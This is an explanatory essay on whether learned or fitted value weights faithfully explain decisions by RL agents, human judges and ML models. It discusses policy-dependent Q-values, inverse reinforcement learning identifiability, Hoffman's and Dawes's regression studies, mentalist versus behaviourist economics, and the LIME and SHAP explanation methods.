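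Other evidence suggests that the labels capture something real. With three groups of travellers instead of one, the match was 84.5%. The program formed the groups without using the purpose of the trips, yet business travellers made up 23% of the group that cared most about time, compared with 9% of all travellers. Shoppers made up 16% of the group that cared most about cost, compared with 8% overall.

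The researchers acknowledge that using readable weights makes their model less accurate. A neural network with no named values matched 96.4% of the choices, although a network that flexible may have memorised some of them. They conclude that the travellers' preferences are too complex to be captured by a weighted sum of a few simple values, and they present their method as a compromise between accuracy and explanation. They also list as a limitation that the learned scores are difficult to interpret.

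*Learning the Value Systems of Agents* similarly says that the weighted sum makes differences in priorities explicit, both within one agent and across a society. It claims only that the model may represent the outcomes of people's reasoning well enough, not that people reason this way. Weights learned from a traveller are still only fitted to that traveller, even when they are built into a software agent that uses them to book trains.

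### Scores that depend on what the agent does later

Even a perfectly accurate Q-value describes the future under only one policy. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows this in its notation by marking each part of the Q-value with π, the symbol for the policy. Changing the weights can change the policy, which can then change the Q-values.

Suppose the fast route leads to a junction where the car can cross a mountain pass or take a valley road. The safe route avoids the junction.

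| Plan | Speed | Safety | Total at weights 0.6 and 0.4 | Total at weights 0.5 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast route, then the pass | 8 | 3 | 6.00 | 5.50 |
| Fast route, then the valley | 5.5 | 6.6 | 5.94 | 6.05 |
| Safe route | 5 | 7 | 5.80 | 6.00 |

At a speed weight of 0.6, the car will cross the pass, so the program gives the fast route scores of 8 and 3. The earlier calculation kept those scores fixed, so the car switched to the safe route below 4/7. But if the car learns a new policy for weights of 0.5 and 0.5, it will take the valley road at the junction, which changes the fast route's scores to 5.5 and 6.6. The car still chooses the fast route, and switches to the safe one only when the speed weight falls below 4/9, or about 0.44.

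The original explanation used the correct weights and scores, but it was wrong about when the car would have chosen differently. The result also depends on how the engineer runs the test. If the engineer changes the weight to 0.5 without letting the program relearn its Q-values, the car does switch to the safe route, because the old Q-values are still based on the fast route leading over the pass.

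*Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation* avoids this error by calculating a complete new plan for each alternative. When the system compares the robot's route with a shorter one, the expected number of collisions for the shorter route accounts for everything the robot would do on it. This requires a new optimisation for every comparison and a model of the building that the program can plan with.

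A Q-value also doesn't show when the reward will come. In *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (2024), an agent can collect coins or treasure chests, and splitting the reward by type shows which it expects to collect but not how soon. Similarly, a safety score of 3 could mean slight danger throughout the journey or one very dangerous junction near the end.

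A Q-value is an average, so it also hides risk. Mannion and colleagues compare an action that always earns a reward of 1 with one that earns 0 or 2 with equal probability. Both have an expected reward of 1, so an agent that stores only averages can't distinguish them, and a passenger who reads its explanation can't either.

### Weights used only in training

Many trained agents don't contain any value weights. Engineers can multiply the rewards by weights during training and teach a neural network to output actions directly. After training, the weights remain in the training program, and the agent chooses its actions using only the network.

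If the weights are used only in training, values of 0.6 and 0.4 help explain why training produced this network rather than another. They don't explain what the network calculates on the road, just as an exam's marking scheme doesn't show how a student solved the problems. If every fast route in training used a motorway, the network may have learned to choose motorways. It would then choose one even when roadworks had made it the slower route, and the 0.6 weight on speed wouldn't explain why.

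Changing the weight after training would have no effect on such a car. Engineers could train another network with a speed weight of 0.5 and see what it does, but that would test the training process, not the network that made the original choice.

A learned reward can predict preferences accurately and still produce poor behaviour. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) extended value-system learning to groups of agents that make long sequences of decisions. The researchers first applied the method from the train study to a smaller version of the firefighter simulation. In a test, the learned values and weights reproduced 91.5% of the simulated firefighters' preferences. But policies trained on the learned rewards were incompetent, because the rewards gave poor guidance in situations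 that the original comparisons had not covered.

A later version keeps collecting new comparisons, using behaviour that the policies produce while they are learning. This raised the match to 96.8%, and the policies came close to the best possible trade-offs between professionalism and proximity. However, only 47.1% of the learned sets of weights led to a policy exactly on the line of best trade-offs. In some runs, two groups of firefighters had different weights and different preferences but ended up with the same policy. Someone who compared only the weights would have expected the two groups to act differently.

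These were small simulations, and the networks received the weights as an input, so the weights could still influence them after training. If an agent doesn't receive the weights, we have even less reason to treat them as a description of its decisions.

The same distinction applies to chatbots. Developers often train a *reward model*, a network that scores possible answers, and then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. Some reward models score attributes such as helpfulness, accuracy and brevity separately, then combine the scores using weights. Those weights can explain why the reward model scored one answer above another. But the chatbot is a different network, and it may write short answers without calculating anything that corresponds to the weight on brevity.

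If the chatbot wrote ten answers and the reward model picked the one to show the user, the weights would cause the selection. A developer could change them to see which answer the model would pick instead. But the weights still wouldn't explain how the chatbot came up with any of the ten answers.

### Weights that change with the situation

A single list of weights can be accurate for one decision but misleading for the next. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents* gives the example of drivers who usually prefer efficiency but prioritise sustainability in densely populated areas. It suggests switching between sets of weights according to rules that people can read, such as the branches of a decision tree.

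If something else sets the weights, a full explanation has to include it. Suppose a car lowers its speed weight from 0.6 to 0.4 when it rains and therefore takes the safe route. It is true that safety had a weight of 0.6, but a passenger who wasn't told about the rain would expect the same weight on a dry day. If a neural network chooses the weights for each trip, even the engineers may not know what made it lower the speed weight.

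Other rules don't correspond to fixed weights. Mannion and colleagues recommend that some agents first keep the risk of an accident below a limit and only then pursue other aims. For example, suppose the car has a third route that scores 6.4 for speed and 4.8 for safety, and a rule to take the fastest route with a safety score of at least 4. It will take the third route. No weighted sum with positive weights would rank that route first, because either the original fast route or the original safe route would always have a higher total. Any weights offered as the reason for this choice would therefore be wrong.

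Writing "speed 0.6, safety 0.4" in a language model's prompt only adds text to its input. The model might compute the weighted sum, treat the numbers as a rough indication that speed matters more, or ignore them. The developer can test this by giving the model the route scores and changing the weights in the prompt. A model that computes the weighted sum should switch routes at a speed weight of 4/7. If it chooses the fast route at both 0.6 and 0.2, it isn't computing that sum.

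Language models can fail to serve a user's weighted preferences even when they try to adapt to them. Li and colleagues tested 21 models on ten kinds of task and scored each answer by how well it suited the user on each attribute, multiplied by the attribute's weight. In 29.0% of cases, the answer a model tried to personalise suited the user worse than a generic one. The models had to discover the preferences by asking questions, but they asked only 1.42 on average in the five turns available, so many of the failures may have come from not knowing the preferences rather than disregarding them. Whatever the cause, we can't assume that the weights in a user's profile describe how the model chose its answer.

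A developer who wants the weights to have a fixed effect can ask the language model only for the attribute scores and let ordinary code multiply them by the weights and add the results. If the scores stay the same, the code will switch routes at a weight of exactly 4/7. But the scores still come from the language model, so the developer has to check what affects the "safety" score, for example by changing a road's lighting or accident record and seeing whether the score changes.

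## Can weights fitted to choices show how the choices were made?

An engineer can change a weight built into a program and see what the program then chooses. Someone who studies a human tenant, or a program they can't open, has only a record of choices and the weights they fitted to it. Even if those weights predict the next choice very well, the tenant may have used different weights or may not have computed a weighted sum at all.

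### Predicting a judge without describing one

Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, asked how clinicians turn facts about a person into a judgment. His judges saw each person only as a row of numbers, such as test scores, and he used regression to find the weighted sum of those numbers that best matched each judge's ratings. One judge rated the intelligence of 100 people from nine items of information, and the weighted sum correlated 0.948 with these ratings. When the judge rated the same people again several days later, the reliability of the ratings was only 0.876. The weighted sum therefore accounted for practically everything consistent in the judge's ratings.

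Hoffman warned that even perfect prediction would not show that a judge was adding up weighted scores. For positive scores, X + Y and √(X² + Y² + 2XY) always give the same number, although the first takes one addition and the second needs squares, a product and a square root. We can't tell from a record of judgments which calculation this judge did.

Hoffman compared his regression formulas to chemical ones, which can be correct without specifying the underlying structure. Calcite and aragonite are both calcium carbonate (CaCO₃), but optical tests show that their crystals have different structures. Hoffman called his models *paramorphic*, after *paramorph*, the mineralogists' term for calcite that has formed from aragonite.

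Hoffman wrote that nobody knows how accurately the weighted-average formula represents the underlying process, so some judges may compute such an average. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, took him to mean something stronger, that judges don't compute one.

A more complicated formula isn't necessarily closer to the process either. One psychologist in Hoffman's paper rated people's sociability and described looking for patterns, such as pairs of scores that mattered only when both were extreme. Hoffman built these patterns into a model, and its predictions correlated 0.88 with the ratings, while those of a plain weighted sum correlated 0.91. The psychologist may have misdescribed the method, Hoffman may have translated the description badly, or the sum may have closely imitated the patterns, as it can with many patterns. The difference between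 the two correlations doesn't show which of these happened.

### A tenant who never weighs anything

X + Y and the longer formula are the same function written in two ways, but a weighted sum can even reproduce the choices of someone who follows an entirely different rule.

Suppose a tenant cares about three features of a flat, in strict order of priority: permission to keep pets, a balcony and parking. If only one of two flats allows pets, the tenant takes it without considering the other two features. If the flats tie on pets, the tenant compares balconies, and looks at parking only if they tie again.

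An observer gives these attributes weights of 4, 2 and 1. The eight possible kinds of flat make 28 different pairs, and the weighted sum predicts the tenant's choice in all 28. This is because each weight is larger than the sum of the later ones, so lower priorities can never outweigh a higher one. Weights of 100, 10 and 1 have the same property and also predict every choice.

| | Pets | Balcony | Parking | Total with weights 4, 2, 1 | Total with weights 100, 10, 1 |
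|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat C | yes | no | no | 4 | 100 |
| Flat D | no | yes | yes | 3 | 11 |

With weights of 4, 2 and 1, the tenant appears to have narrowly preferred C and to value a balcony half as much as permission to keep a pet. With weights of 100, 10 and 1, the tenant appears to have strongly preferred C and to value a balcony a tenth as much. Both descriptions are wrong because the tenant never considered the balcony, and so never made the trade-off that the contributions of −2 and −1 represent.

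The weights still have some use as an explanation. Under both lists, pets contribute most to the choice of C, and pets were the reason for it. An explanation would be faithful here if it named only the main factor, but not if it described how the drawbacks were outweighed.

Ordinary logistic regression wouldn't converge to either list. Since the tenant never makes a mistake, doubling all the weights always makes the record more probable, so no finite weights fit best. The weights the program prints depend on when it stops, or on a penalty the programmer added to keep them small.

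An observer could learn more about how a tenant chooses if the tenant sometimes made mistakes. A tenant who weighs the attributes at 4, 2 and 1, with logistic noise, would choose C over D about 73% of the time, and a flat that allows pets over an otherwise identical one about 98% of the time. We would expect the priority tenant to make mistakes equally often in both cases, since both choices depend only on which flat allows pets. An observer could repeat both choices and compare how often the tenant makes mistakes in each, but this test assumes that the priority tenant's mistakes come from misreading the entry on pets and not from something else, such as boredom.

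Graded attributes provide a better test. Suppose the tenant puts quiet first and cheapness second, each scored from 0 to 1. Flat E is quieter, and flat F scores 0.7 higher on cheapness. The observer then gradually reduces E's lead on quiet.

| E's lead on quiet | Weights 4 and 2 | Weights 100 and 10 | Strict priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | E (2.0 against 1.4) | E (50 against 7) | E |
| 0.1 | F (0.4 against 1.4) | E (10 against 7) | E |
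| 0.05 | F (0.2 against 1.4) | F (5 against 7) | E |

A weighted sum switches to F once E's lead in quiet becomes small enough, however large the weight on quiet, whereas the priority tenant never switches. If both attributes vary continuously, no rule that gives each flat a single number can reproduce strict priority in every possible comparison.

A finite record still can't rule out every weighted sum. If the tenant chooses E at a lead of 0.05, the observer can raise the weights to 1,000 and 10 to fit that choice too. Real tenants also can't hear tiny differences, so someone who puts quiet first may treat a lead of 0.01 as a tie and take the cheaper flat. The test can therefore distinguish strict priority from moderate weights, but not from very unequal ones. Observers can't assume either rule, since *Fast and effective* classified 59% of its 26 participants as using a weighted sum and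 29% as using a priority order.

### Different weights with nearly the same predictions

Suppose an observer knows that the tenant does add up weighted scores. High accuracy still may not say much about the weights. Dawes gives the example of two formulas, X + 2Y and 2X + Y, which disagree completely about which attribute matters more. If X and Y are uncorrelated and vary equally, the results of the two formulas correlate 0.80. (Their covariance is 2 + 2 = 4 and each has a variance of 1 + 4 = 5.)

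If a tenant chooses between pairs of flats whose differences follow a normal distribution, the formulas pick the same flat about 80% of the time. When X and Y have a correlation of 0.5, agreement rises to about 88%, so an observer who had the weights swapped would still predict most of the tenant's choices.

Dawes and Bernard Corrigan tested how much weights matter in five datasets. In most of them, human judges tried to predict something about people, such as students' grades. Dawes and Corrigan compared the judges' accuracy with that of weights fitted to each judge's predictions. They then tried 10,000 sets of weights for each dataset that were random except for having sensible signs, and also tried equal weights. The table gives the average correlation with the true outcome.

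| What the judges predicted | Judges themselves | Weights fitted to the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Grades, judges in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Grades, judges in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later faculty ratings | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

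The fitted weights were more accurate than the judges every time. Many researchers had taken this as a sign that regression captures a judge's expertise and removes the inconsistency. But random weights did about as well as the fitted ones, and equal weights did better. Dawes explains this by a *flat maximum*, meaning that accuracy changes very little when the weights vary near their best possible values.

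These figures measure how well the formulas predicted grades and diagnoses, so they don't prove that random weights would have reproduced the judges' ratings. But the calculation with X + 2Y applies to any weighted sum. A researcher who reports that the fitted weights predict 85% of a tenant's choices should therefore also report how well quite different weights predict them.

The flat maximum holds only if the weights have the right signs and the attributes aren't negatively correlated. If X and Y have a correlation of −0.5, the correlation between the two formulas drops to 0.5 and they agree on only about two choices in three. Flats on the market often have negatively correlated attributes, because quiet ones cost more.

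Dawes describes a case in which the Denver police had to choose a new bullet. All but eight of the candidates were inferior to some other bullet when judged on both stopping effectiveness and the probability of harm. Any sensible weights would have led to one of these eight, so the weights mattered only for choosing among them. An observer who wants to learn a tenant's weights should likewise leave out pairs in which one flat is better in every way, and ask the tenant to choose between quiet, expensive flats and noisy, cheap ones.

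### A weight on something the judge never saw

Regression can also give a large weight to information that a judge didn't have. Hoffman took an example from a statistics textbook. Call the judgment 0 and the two predictors 1 and 2. The judgment has a correlation of 0.400 with predictor 1 and none with predictor 2, and the predictors have a correlation of 0.707 with each other. With standardised scores, the regression weights are

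β₁ = (r₀₁ − r₀₂r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂²) = 0.400 / 0.5 = 0.800

β₂ = (r₀₂ − r₀₁r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂²) = −0.283 / 0.5 = −0.566

Predictor 2 is uncorrelated with the judgment but gets a weight of −0.566. Statisticians call it a *suppressor* because it cancels a part of predictor 1 that is unrelated to the judgment. Hoffman points out that predictor 2 would get the same weight even if the judge had no access to it.

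An interviewer might rate applicants only on the ability they show in conversation. Suppose a researcher later tries to explain those ratings using each applicant's hours of coaching and score on an entrance test, which reflects ability and coaching equally. The regression estimates ability by subtracting coaching from the test score, so coaching gets a negative weight. That weight, −0.566, looks like a prejudice against coached applicants, but the interviewer didn't know who had been coached.

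Hoffman's remedy was to replace regression weights with *relative weights*. He multiplied each regression weight by that predictor's own correlation with the judgment, then divided by R², the share of the variation in judgments that the whole formula predicts:

relative weight of predictor i = βᵢr₀ᵢ / R²

Here R² is 0.800 × 0.400 + (−0.566) × 0 = 0.32. Predictor 1 gets a relative weight of 0.32 / 0.32 = 1, and predictor 2 gets 0. Relative weights add up to 1, so they also make it easier to compare judges whose ratings differ in predictability.

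Hoffman then checked the opposite danger, that an ignored item might get credit because it is correlated with one the judge used. Suppose a judge rates pupils' intelligence from their school records and ignores their fathers' IQs. If the fathers' IQs are correlated with the school records, they will still be correlated with the ratings. But when that is the only connection, r₀₂ equals r₀₁r₁₂, so the fathers' IQs get a regression weight of zero and therefore a relative weight of zero.

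Relative weights can also be misleading, as regression weights are about the interviewer who never saw the hours of coaching. Suppose a different interviewer sees both the test scores and the hours, and deliberately marks down applicants who had a lot of coaching, using weights of 0.800 on the scores and −0.566 on the hours, with some random variation. The three correlations are exactly the same as before, so coaching again gets a relative weight of 0, even though this interviewer would give a higher rating if someone reduced the hours on the form.

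A researcher cannot distinguish the two interviewers from the correlations alone. The researcher has to know what information the interviewers had, or change it and see whether the ratings change. Hoffman's experiments controlled the information by giving the judges only a fixed set of scores. A researcher who also makes up the profiles can keep the scores uncorrelated, so neither problem arises.

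### Rewards that leave behaviour unchanged

When an agent makes a sequence of decisions, even more explanations fit the same behaviour. The agent may take an action for the reward it brings immediately or for what it makes possible later, and an observer sees only the action. This limits *inverse reinforcement learning*, the attempt to infer an agent's rewards from its behaviour. Even an observer who knows the agent's exact policy, meaning the probability of every action in every situation, can't work out the rewards from it.

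Some of this uncertainty is harmless. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider agents that always act optimally in a task that never ends. Multiplying all the rewards by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to each, never changes what such an agent does. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 are therefore equivalent to 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. With logistic noise, however, scaling up the rewards makes the agent more consistent, as it did with the tenant's weights, so an observer who knows the level of noise can learn the scale of the rewards.

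Other changes alter the apparent reasons for an action. Give every situation s an arbitrary number Φ(s), called its *potential*, and change the reward for taking action a and moving to situation s′ as follows:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the *discount factor*, the fraction of its value that a reward keeps when it comes one step later. Suppose a driver has a discount factor of 0.9, and one junction has a potential of 5 while every other place has 0. The driver gets an extra 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 for reaching the junction and loses 5 on leaving it. If the driver leaves one step later, that loss is discounted to 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, which cancels the gain. A driver who likes reaching the junction and dislikes leaving it therefore behaves exactly like one who doesn't care about it.

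Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that when an agent's choices have logistic noise, an observer can freely choose one number for each situation and still fit the agent's behaviour. If there are n situations with k actions in each, there are nk unknown rewards. The probabilities of the actions in a situation must add up to 1, so behaviour supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, which is n too few to determine the rewards. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), the economists Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar had already proved essentially the same result in 2002.

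*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) shows that the logarithm of each action's probability is a reward function that always fits. It rewards the agent for doing whatever it usually does, so it predicts the behaviour perfectly but isn't a plausible reason for it.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a further ambiguity in rewards that depend on an action's outcome. Suppose the driver can cross a river by a bridge, worth 8, or try a ferry that runs on half of all days. Catching the ferry is worth 10 and missing it is worth 0, so trying it is worth 5 on average. Rewards of 1,000 for catching it and −990 for missing it also average 5, so they produce the same behaviour. For two standard models of noisy agents, Skalse and Abate prove that two reward functions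 lead to the same policy only if they differ by potentials, by shifts of reward between outcomes that keep the average the same, or by both.

All the rewards that fit such a noisy agent rank every possible policy in the same order, as long as the environment doesn't change, so Skalse and Abate call the ambiguity unproblematic for someone who wants to find the best policy in that environment. If the agent is perfectly optimal, the observer learns which actions are best but usually not how the others rank. In both cases, the observer can't tell from the choices alone why the driver went to the junction, because some of the rewards that fit make the junction a goal and others make it only a place on the way.

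The ambiguity also matters once the environment changes. If the ferry starts running on 51% of days, trying it is worth 5.1 with the original rewards, so the driver keeps using the bridge. With rewards of 1,000 and −990, trying it is worth 24.9, so an observer who had inferred those rewards would wrongly expect the driver to switch. Changing the discount factor to 0.5 would make the invented rewards at the junction worth 4.5 − 2.5 = +2 instead of zero. Skalse and Abate prove that there is no guarantee against such errors if the outcome probabilities or the discount factor change even slightly.

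### More data or more assumptions

Changing the environment can also help the observer. Cao and colleagues show that an observer who watches the same noisy agent under two different discount factors, or in environments that differ enough, can recover the reward for each situation and action up to a single constant. Amin and Singh let the observer design the environments. If every design is possible, the number of experiments needed grows only logarithmically, and the only remaining uncertainty is the choice of units, which is harmless.

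Both results require the agent to keep the same rewards in each environment and the observer to know how the agent plans. These requirements may hold for a mouse over an afternoon, but they are less plausible for a tenant observed first as a student and then as a parent.

The alternative is to restrict the rewards in advance. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that one restriction for each situation leaves as many unknown rewards as there are independent choice probabilities, so behaviour can determine them. For example, an economist might assume that doing nothing is always worth 0. This assumption gives a unique answer, but the answer is wrong if doing nothing is worse in some situations than in others.

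A value-weight model is a very strong restriction of this kind, because with three attributes there are only three numbers to find, however many flats the tenant sees. For one-off choices with logistic noise of a known size, the record determines the weights if no attribute's differences between flats can be calculated from those of the other attributes. If every quiet flat is on an upper floor and every noisy one is on a lower floor, then weights on quiet and floor height of 0.3 and 0, 0 and 0.3, or 0.15 each all fit equally well. Showing the tenant a quiet basement flat would distinguish between these weights, but it wouldn't help if the tenant cares about the view and the view isn't on the list of attributes.

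The tenant's beliefs can also affect the weights. Someone who rents next to a building site may not mind noise, or may think the work will end next week. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes that beliefs are easier to infer when the reward is known, as when a serving player gets 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing. Someone observing a tenant usually knows neither the reward nor the beliefs. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) concludes that an agent's behaviour only partly reveals its picture of the world, which limits what anyone can predict about the agent in new situations.

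### Goals and mistakes

So far we have assumed that the observer knows how the agent gets from its rewards to its actions. But people make systematic mistakes, so the observer is uncertain about this too.

Skalse and Abate (2025) give the example of a gym in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*. Buying a membership has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16, and enjoying the benefits afterwards has a reward of 30. The person divides a reward by 2 if it is one step away and by 3 if it is two steps away, a form of *hyperbolic discounting* that fits human behaviour better than a constant discount factor. Before the person buys the membership, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = +1. Once they have it, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they go home without exercising.

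The person bought the membership to exercise and then didn't. An observer who assumed that people carry out their plans would conclude that owning the membership was pleasant in itself. Skalse and Abate prove that for agents with this kind of discounting, observing behaviour generally isn't enough to identify the policy that would be best for them.

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) treat the problem in general. They model a person as a reward function and a *planner*, which turns rewards into actions and includes all the person's biases and errors. An observer who knows the person's policy perfectly tries to split it into these two parts. They show that every reward function fits, because some planner would always turn it into the observed policy.

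For example, the tenant with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 picks the flat with the higher total. A tenant with weights of −0.5, −0.3 and −0.2 who always picks the flat with the lower total makes the same choices. This second tenant prefers expensive, noisy, remote flats but always chooses against that preference. That description is absurd, but it fits every choice. Observing choices in new environments doesn't rule it out, because the second tenant can make the same mistake there.

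Such descriptions are hard to reject as needlessly complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the description. Reversing both the reward and the planner adds very little to the program, so the description of the perverse tenant is about as simple as that of the ordinary one. Some useless descriptions are close to the simplest possible. One combines a reward of zero for everything with a planner that performs the observed actions whatever the reward. Another has a person who thinks only of the present moment and gets a reward of 1 for each action they actually take.

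Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the true description is probably more complicated than these, because it would have to include the exact size of every human bias. In one experiment, people's bids for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. This part of the argument is a conjecture, and the comparison of lengths assumes a reasonable programming language. The result about reversed rewards doesn't depend on the conjecture, and it is enough on its own to show that an observer can't use simplicity to tell which way a person's preferences point.

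The observer has to assume which behaviour counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a *normative assumption*, because observation alone can't supply it. Suppose the tenant keeps renting flats with high service charges. The tenant either doesn't mind the charges or overlooks them. The observer could print the full monthly cost in large type and see whether the tenant now avoids these flats. If so, most people would conclude that the tenant had been overlooking the charges. That inference assumes that large type corrects a mistake rather than creating a new dislike. The assumption is reasonable, and people regularly make similar ones about each other, often reaching the same conclusions.

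A rough assumption about the agent's errors is sometimes good enough. Skalse and Abate's 2024 paper examines the Boltzmann-rational model, in which better actions are more probable and the logistic function sets the probabilities. An observer who uses this model can still learn which policy is best if the agent's behaviour is noisy in some other way, as long as the best action is always the most probable and every action has some chance. To learn how all the policies rank, the observer can be wrong only about the level of noise. The tenant who regularly overlooks service charges fails even the easier condition, because a worse flat becomes the more probable choice.

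### Is prediction all that a model owes us?

Hoffman thought regression models were worth keeping despite his warning about process. In his view, a mathematical model has to predict one set of events from another and lead to new testable claims. It doesn't have to resemble anything inside the judge, and he doubted that a resemblance would necessarily help us understand nature better.

Economists used to treat utility as an amount of satisfaction, but many now treat it as a summary of choices. *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (Dietrich and List, 2016) discusses a defence of "mindless economics" that Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer published in 2008. They hold that only choices are evidence for an economic theory and that a theory means nothing beyond the choices it predicts, so two theories that predict the same choices are the same theory.

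This *behaviourist* view removes the difficulty about the tenant with the three priorities. If all flats differ only in yes/no attributes, strict priority, weights of 4, 2 and 1, and weights of 100, 10 and 1 all predict the same choices. A behaviourist therefore counts them as one theory written in three ways, and it makes no sense to ask which is true. But a behaviourist can't use the weights to explain a choice. If "a weight of 0.3 on quiet" is shorthand for a pattern in the tenant's choices, then saying the tenant took flat B because of this weight means only that they took B because it is the sort of flat they take.

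Dietrich and List defend *mentalism*, the view that preferences and beliefs are real states of mind that cause behaviour. They accuse Gul and Pesendorfer of confusing the evidence for a theory with its content. Archaeologists have only pots and ruins to study, but their theories are about how people lived. Similarly, an economist who has only choices to study can have a theory about minds. Dietrich and List add that scientists normally accept the existence of whatever their best theories require, such as electrons, and that the best theories of choice require preferences and beliefs.

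An example from Amartya Sen illustrates the difference. A dinner guest who can choose between a large, a medium and a small apple takes the medium one. If there is no large apple, the guest takes the small one. No fixed ranking of apples produces both choices. The guest may be avoiding the largest apple out of politeness, seeking the host's approval, or following some other social rule. These explanations predict the same choices at this table, but they differ on what the guest would do elsewhere and would sincerely say about it.

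*Functionalism and the role of psychology in economics* objects that Dietrich and List's own account undermines the contrast. They identify a mental state by the role it plays, and the paper argues that claims about such roles turn into claims about which inputs lead to which outputs. That may be right, but it doesn't make all accurate models equivalent. The tenant with strict priorities and the tenant who weighs attributes are disposed to choose differently once the attributes are graded, even if no one has tested either tenant yet.

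The argument from electrons is weaker for weights than for preferences. It gives us reason to believe that the tenant really preferred B to A, but it doesn't show that the tenant multiplied 0.3 by 0.7, because theories without multiplication can explain the same preference. Dietrich and List themselves say that several explanations routinely fit the same choices, and that researchers should then look for other kinds of evidence.

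Hoffman's standard is enough for a rental website that only shows the tenant suitable flats in the same city. The website can use weights of 4, 2 and 1 or 100, 10 and 1, and the tenant will see the same list. The standard isn't enough if the website gives landlords an estimate of how much rent the tenant would pay for a balcony. The two sets of weights give very different estimates, and a tenant with strict priorities wouldn't give up the right to keep a pet for any balcony. The standard also isn't enough if the website chooses a flat on the tenant's behalf, because it would repeat the tenant's mistakes about service charges as well as follow their preferences.

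To explain a particular choice, the website would need evidence of how the tenant made it. It could hide each attribute behind a button and record which ones the tenant opens. A tenant who opens only "pets" for both flats and then signs for C can't have weighed the balcony, even though weights of 4, 2 and 1 predict the choice correctly.

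## Can a simple weighted summary explain a complex learned model?

Suppose the rental website replaces its weighted sum with a neural network that scores each flat. Nobody can follow the network's arithmetic, so the developers fit a short list of weights to its outputs and show the tenant that list. They have much better evidence than someone studying a tenant's limited record of choices, because they can invent as many flats as they like, change one attribute at a time and get a score for each flat. But the network may still not compute anything like a weighted sum.

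### LIME: a weighted sum for one decision

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced a widely used method called LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). "Local" means that the weights only have to match the model near one case. To explain the network's score for flat B, LIME takes these steps:

1. It describes flat B as a row of switches, one for each attribute. A switch that is on keeps B's own value, and a switch that is off replaces it with a neutral value.
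2. It turns off switches at random to make thousands of variations on flat B.
3. It runs the network on each variation and records the score.
4. It gives each variation an importance of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the variation's distance from flat B and σ sets the size of the neighbourhood.
5. It looks for the weighted sum of a few attributes that best reproduces the scores, counting errors on the important variations most.

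The resulting weights apply to flat B and flats like it. Another flat gets another list, because the network may respond differently there.

Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a program that classified internet posts as being about Christianity or atheism. The program classified 94% of new posts correctly, so it looked trustworthy. But LIME gave high weights to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. The program had learned a pattern specific to this collection that wouldn't help it classify posts from elsewhere.

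LIME can only explain a decision in terms of the parts of the input it switches on and off. For a photograph, it hides patches of the image. If a model classes sepia-toned photographs as "retro", no patch is responsible, so LIME can't identify the reason. A weighted sum may also fit badly if the model's output changes direction sharply near the case being explained. The developer can check for this by measuring how well the sum reproduces the model's outputs on variations of that case.

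### SHAP: dividing the output among the attributes

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, ask how much of a model's output to credit to each attribute. Their method, SHAP, uses *Shapley values*, which game theorists use to divide the proceeds of a joint project among its members.

SHAP needs a baseline for comparison, such as the average flat. It changes the baseline's attributes to flat B's values one at a time and records how much each change moves the score. The effect of a change can depend on which attributes have already changed, so SHAP averages over every possible order. For attribute i, this gives

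φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other attributes, and n is the total number of attributes. The term v(S) is the model's output when only the attributes in S have flat B's values. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the attributes in S come before attribute i. Ten attributes form 1,024 sets, and each further attribute doubles that number, so programs usually estimate the result from a sample.

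If the model is itself a weighted sum and flat A is the baseline, SHAP returns each attribute's contribution to the choice of flat B.

Lundberg and Lee prove that only Shapley values meet three conditions for dividing a model's output among its attributes. The attributes' shares must add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output. A missing attribute must get nothing. If the model changes so that an attribute adds at least as much as before in every combination, its share must not fall. They also show that LIME would produce Shapley values if it used one particular formula to weight each variation, but its usual formula doesn't.

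### An offer that must be both cheap and safe

Suppose a purchasing program outputs 1 (accept) if an offer is both cheap and safe, and 0 otherwise. The baseline is an offer that is neither. If SHAP makes the offer cheap first, the output stays at 0, and making it safe then raises it to 1, so safety gets all the credit. In the opposite order, low price gets all the credit. SHAP averages the two orders, so each feature gets 0.5.

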